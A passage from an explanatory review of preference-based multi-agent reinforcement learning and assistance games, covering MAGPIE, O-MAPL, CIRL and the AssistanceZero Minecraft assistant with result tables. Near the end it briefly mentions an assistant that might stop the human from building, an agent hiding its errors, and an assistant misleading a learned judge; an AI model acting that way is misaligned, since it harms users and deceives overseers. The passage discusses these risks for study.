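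The penalty is larger for actions that are rarer in the data, but it is not a KL penalty. KL divergence averages $\log\pi-\log\pi_b$, and this method leaves out $\log\pi$, the term that keeps a policy's choices varied. Suppose the copy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and all three have the same reward. The best policy under a KL penalty keeps those probabilities, while the best policy under this penalty always chooses A. For a single decision, the method picks the action that a KL-regularised policy would choose most often if $\beta=\omega$.

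The program also keeps the penalty term between −10 and 1, so very large coefficients don't drown out the reward. With a coefficient of 10, every joint action that the copy gives a probability below 37% gets the same maximum penalty.

### Results in four games

They tested the method in Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and serve dishes, and in three games with simple moving agents. In Spread, the agents must cover several landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target and must communicate it. In Tag, three predators chase prey that follows a fixed policy.

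The episodes came from fully trained experts, less trained "rookies", agents acting at random, and teams of experts with one rookie, which supply the one-player deviations. The researchers changed the mixture but kept the dataset size fixed. The table gives the average return (total reward) and its spread. Higher returns are better, so −18.8 is better than −29.0.

| Dataset | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
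|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts expert, one rookie among experts, all rookies, random | −21.2 ± 0.5 | −18.9 ± 0.6 | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
| Half expert, a quarter one rookie among experts, a quarter random | −21.0 ± 0.4 | −18.8 ± 0.6 | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| Three quarters expert, a quarter random | −21.0 ± 0.5 | −18.8 ± 0.4 | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
| Expert only | −21.0 ± 0.6 | −29.0 ± 2.9 | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

In Overcooked, replacing a quarter of the data with one-player deviations raised the average return from 35.3 to 221.8, and results with a second training algorithm were much the same. In Reference, random episodes were enough to remove the problem, and adding deviations didn't help further. In Spread, the mix of data made no difference. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than the diversity of the data.

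These results support using varied data, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. All four tasks are effectively cooperative, and the method maximises the sum of the agents' rewards. The researchers measured that sum rather than the Nash gap, so the tests don't show whether the method finds an equilibrium between agents whose interests conflict.

The poor results from expert data may also have a simpler explanation. When every episode is about equally good, the comparisons contain little information about the reward, even with a single agent. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on expert episodes of Reference gave almost no useful signal. The return of 3.4 in Overcooked is also odd because a good copy of the experts should play well without the final training step. It suggests that this step can spoil good behaviour when the learned reward is poor.

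The penalty for rare actions was essential in Overcooked. The return was 0 with a pessimism coefficient of 0 or 0.1, 149.5 at 1, 238.9 at 10 and 240 at 100. In Tag, the return rose from 4.1 without the penalty to 29.5 at the highest setting. Returns in the other two games changed by only one or two points.

Smoothing the reward raised the return from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference and helped slightly in Spread. It made no difference in Overcooked and slightly lowered the return in Tag. These results fit the assumption behind smoothing, which is that the reward changes gradually. Distance to a landmark does change gradually, but the predators in Tag score only when they catch the prey, so a smooth reward describes that game badly.

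The researchers simulated all the preferences from the true returns, using 9,600 pairs of episodes in Overcooked and 384,000 in each of the other games. In a separate test, they added agents to Spread. With four agents, the trained team easily beat one that acted at random, but with seven it did worse than the random team.

### Which agent gets the credit

Zhang's theory assumes that somebody labels each episode separately for every agent. A person watching a team is more likely to say which of two episodes went better overall. That judgement doesn't show which agent was responsible, just as a judgement on a whole answer doesn't show which sentence made the difference. If a two-agent team earns 6, the comparisons are equally consistent with each agent contributing 3 and with one agent contributing all 6.

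Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, distinguish several ways to collect such feedback:

| What the judge compares | Who gets the credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two episodes of the whole team | The team, and the algorithm has to divide it | Hard to judge when the team is large or varied |
| Two agents in the same episode | The agent that contributed more | Makes little sense if the agents have different jobs |
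| Two clips, considering one agent's part | That agent | Needs a judge for every agent |

*O-MAPL* (2025) uses comparisons of whole episodes. Like direct preference optimisation, it trains policies on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its tests cover StarCraft battles and simulated robots controlled by several agents. Programmed rules or a language model supplied the preferences.

Mu and colleagues' method, MAGPIE, uses a separate teacher for each agent to compare short clips by how well that agent did its job and helped the others. It fits one reward model per teacher, adds up the predicted rewards and trains the team on the total. The teachers keep supplying new comparisons during training, and the program rescores old episodes whenever the reward models change. An extra loss term penalises reward models for scoring clips higher when they look worse for the team as a whole.

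They prove that a policy that maximises the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium for the team's true reward, but the proof depends heavily on their assumptions. They assume that each teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the whole team's expected return. A teacher who can judge that already understands how every agent affects the others, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also assume that an agent's gain is always larger than the combined loss to its teammates.

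An equilibrium may still be a poor result for a team. Suppose two robots carrying a table receive a reward of 1 if both go left, 10 if both go right and 0 if they go different ways. Going left together is an equilibrium because neither robot gains by turning right alone. If each teacher approves only changes that help while the other robot's behavior stays the same, a pair that starts out going left will never switch to going right.

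When the reward models are imperfect, the result is only an approximate equilibrium. If each agent's predicted reward is off by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, an agent could gain at most

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing its policy, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. With three agents, $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the limit is 6. If total rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, the most a team can earn is 100, so this is a useful guarantee. But the proof gives all the learned rewards the same scale. Teachers who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the clips, so their agents' rewards can come out on different scales, and adding them up then gives some agents more weight than others.

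The experiments used three simple games and a simulated mobile phone factory. In the factory, separate agents run circuit-board mounting, assembly and testing, and each chooses a low, medium or high speed. Working faster finishes more phones but uses more energy and can overfill the next stage's queue. In all four tasks, MAGPIE performed nearly as well as QMIX, a standard multi-agent algorithm that was trained on the true reward. It also performed about as well as QMIX in Spread with up to six agents.

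The teachers were hand-written scoring rules, not people. In one game, a rule checked whether an agent had announced the correct landmark. Writing such rules is much like writing a reward function, which preferences were meant to make unnecessary. MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from judgements on the whole team, but the comparison favoured MAGPIE because the researchers gave the other methods a random label whenever the teachers disagreed. The random labels were meant to imitate an overloaded judge, but a real judge might often do better.

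### Teams of language models

Zhang and colleagues cite teams of language models as one motivation for their work. They mention MetaGPT, a system that assigns models different roles in an imaginary software company, and note that models can behave unexpectedly when they interact. But they leave training such teams to future work, and Mu and colleagues don't test language models either. In *O-MAPL*, a language model provides some of the judgements but isn't one of the agents.

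The results for games suggest that dividing credit among the agents would be difficult. A customer who compares two finished programs gives one judgement on the combined work of the models acting as designer, programmer and tester. If the tester missed a bug that the programmer introduced, the comparison doesn't show which of them to correct. Separate judges for each role could help, but they would need to read the messages between the models as well as the finished program.

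A developer could easily generate one-player deviations by replacing or retraining one model and leaving the others unchanged. The developer could not cover every deviation, because almost every change leads to a conversation that the data don't contain, but could cover only those that seem likely or dangerous.

### The human as a player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human one of the players, whereas in the methods described so far people judged what happened from outside the environment. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function, $R(s,a^{\mathrm H},a^{\mathrm R};\theta)$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities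 by watching what the human does.

Because both players get the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that teaching differs from doing the task well. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples.

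| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a clear preference from this and make 90 more. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at the start but gains 4.1 later. At the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

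This matters for any system that learns from demonstrations, because most such systems assume that the person is doing the task as well as possible. People who know a robot is learning from them have good reason to behave differently. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach led to better robot behaviour than expert ones. The teaching demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed the human would make some mistakes. A robot that assumed perfection couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same optimal path, a problem that also arises with comparisons from a perfect judge.

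An assistance game also changes the robot's incentive to mislead people, because its payoff depends on what the human wants rather than what the human approves of. In the earlier software example, an agent with this objective would do better to log its errors than to hide them.

These games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn such a game into a decision problem for a single agent that can't observe everything, but this problem can be enormous, and the solution assumes that the human and robot agree on their policies in advance. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human knows everything relevant to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. *Provably Optimal Learning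 Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still describes it as an open problem to design algorithms that provably learn to play these games optimally. For games of communication, a special case, it proposes a solution in which one player's behaviour changes more steadily than the other's during learning.

### An assistant for building houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built one in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both gain 1 point for every block that either correctly places or removes, and both lose 1 for every mistake.

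PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, mainly learned to do nothing here, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan makes many mistakes at first. Even after several adjustments, its assistant built only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

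AssistanceZero separates working out the house plan from deciding what to do. Its network uses the game's history to predict which block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, how much reward will follow, and which action is best. A search program uses these predictions to try out possible futures before the assistant acts, and the network learns from the search. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

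The method also needs a realistic simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of them. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast, while those that only imitated people made small errors that accumulated, and built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with search and completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

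They then compared the assistant with two others. One was a network trained to predict the builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was the same network after further training to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised stage that comes before RLHF. These are the results with the chosen simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
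|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. With the assistance-game assistant's help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. If a player removed one wrong block, the assistant often removed similar ones, although nobody had programmed it to respond to corrections.

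The study doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because it includes no assistant trained on human comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a judge would struggle to tell whether a step left was better than a step up. But judges could compare clips, as they did for simulated robots in 2017, or whole sessions. The imitating assistant was also at a disadvantage because it had examples of expert help from only nine sessions, while the assistance-game assistant could practise on any number of simulated sessions.

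That practice was possible because the program set the plan for each simulated house, so the true reward was known. With real users, a developer has to guess their goals and how they act on them. An assistance game removes the reward for winning approval, but the assistant may misread what real people do if its model of the human is wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the approach to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and would gain nothing by persuading the simulated user that a failed task had succeeded. It could still gain by misleading the judge, which is a learned model and can make mistakes. For programming, they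 propose replacing the judge with hidden tests, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the user hasn't noticed.
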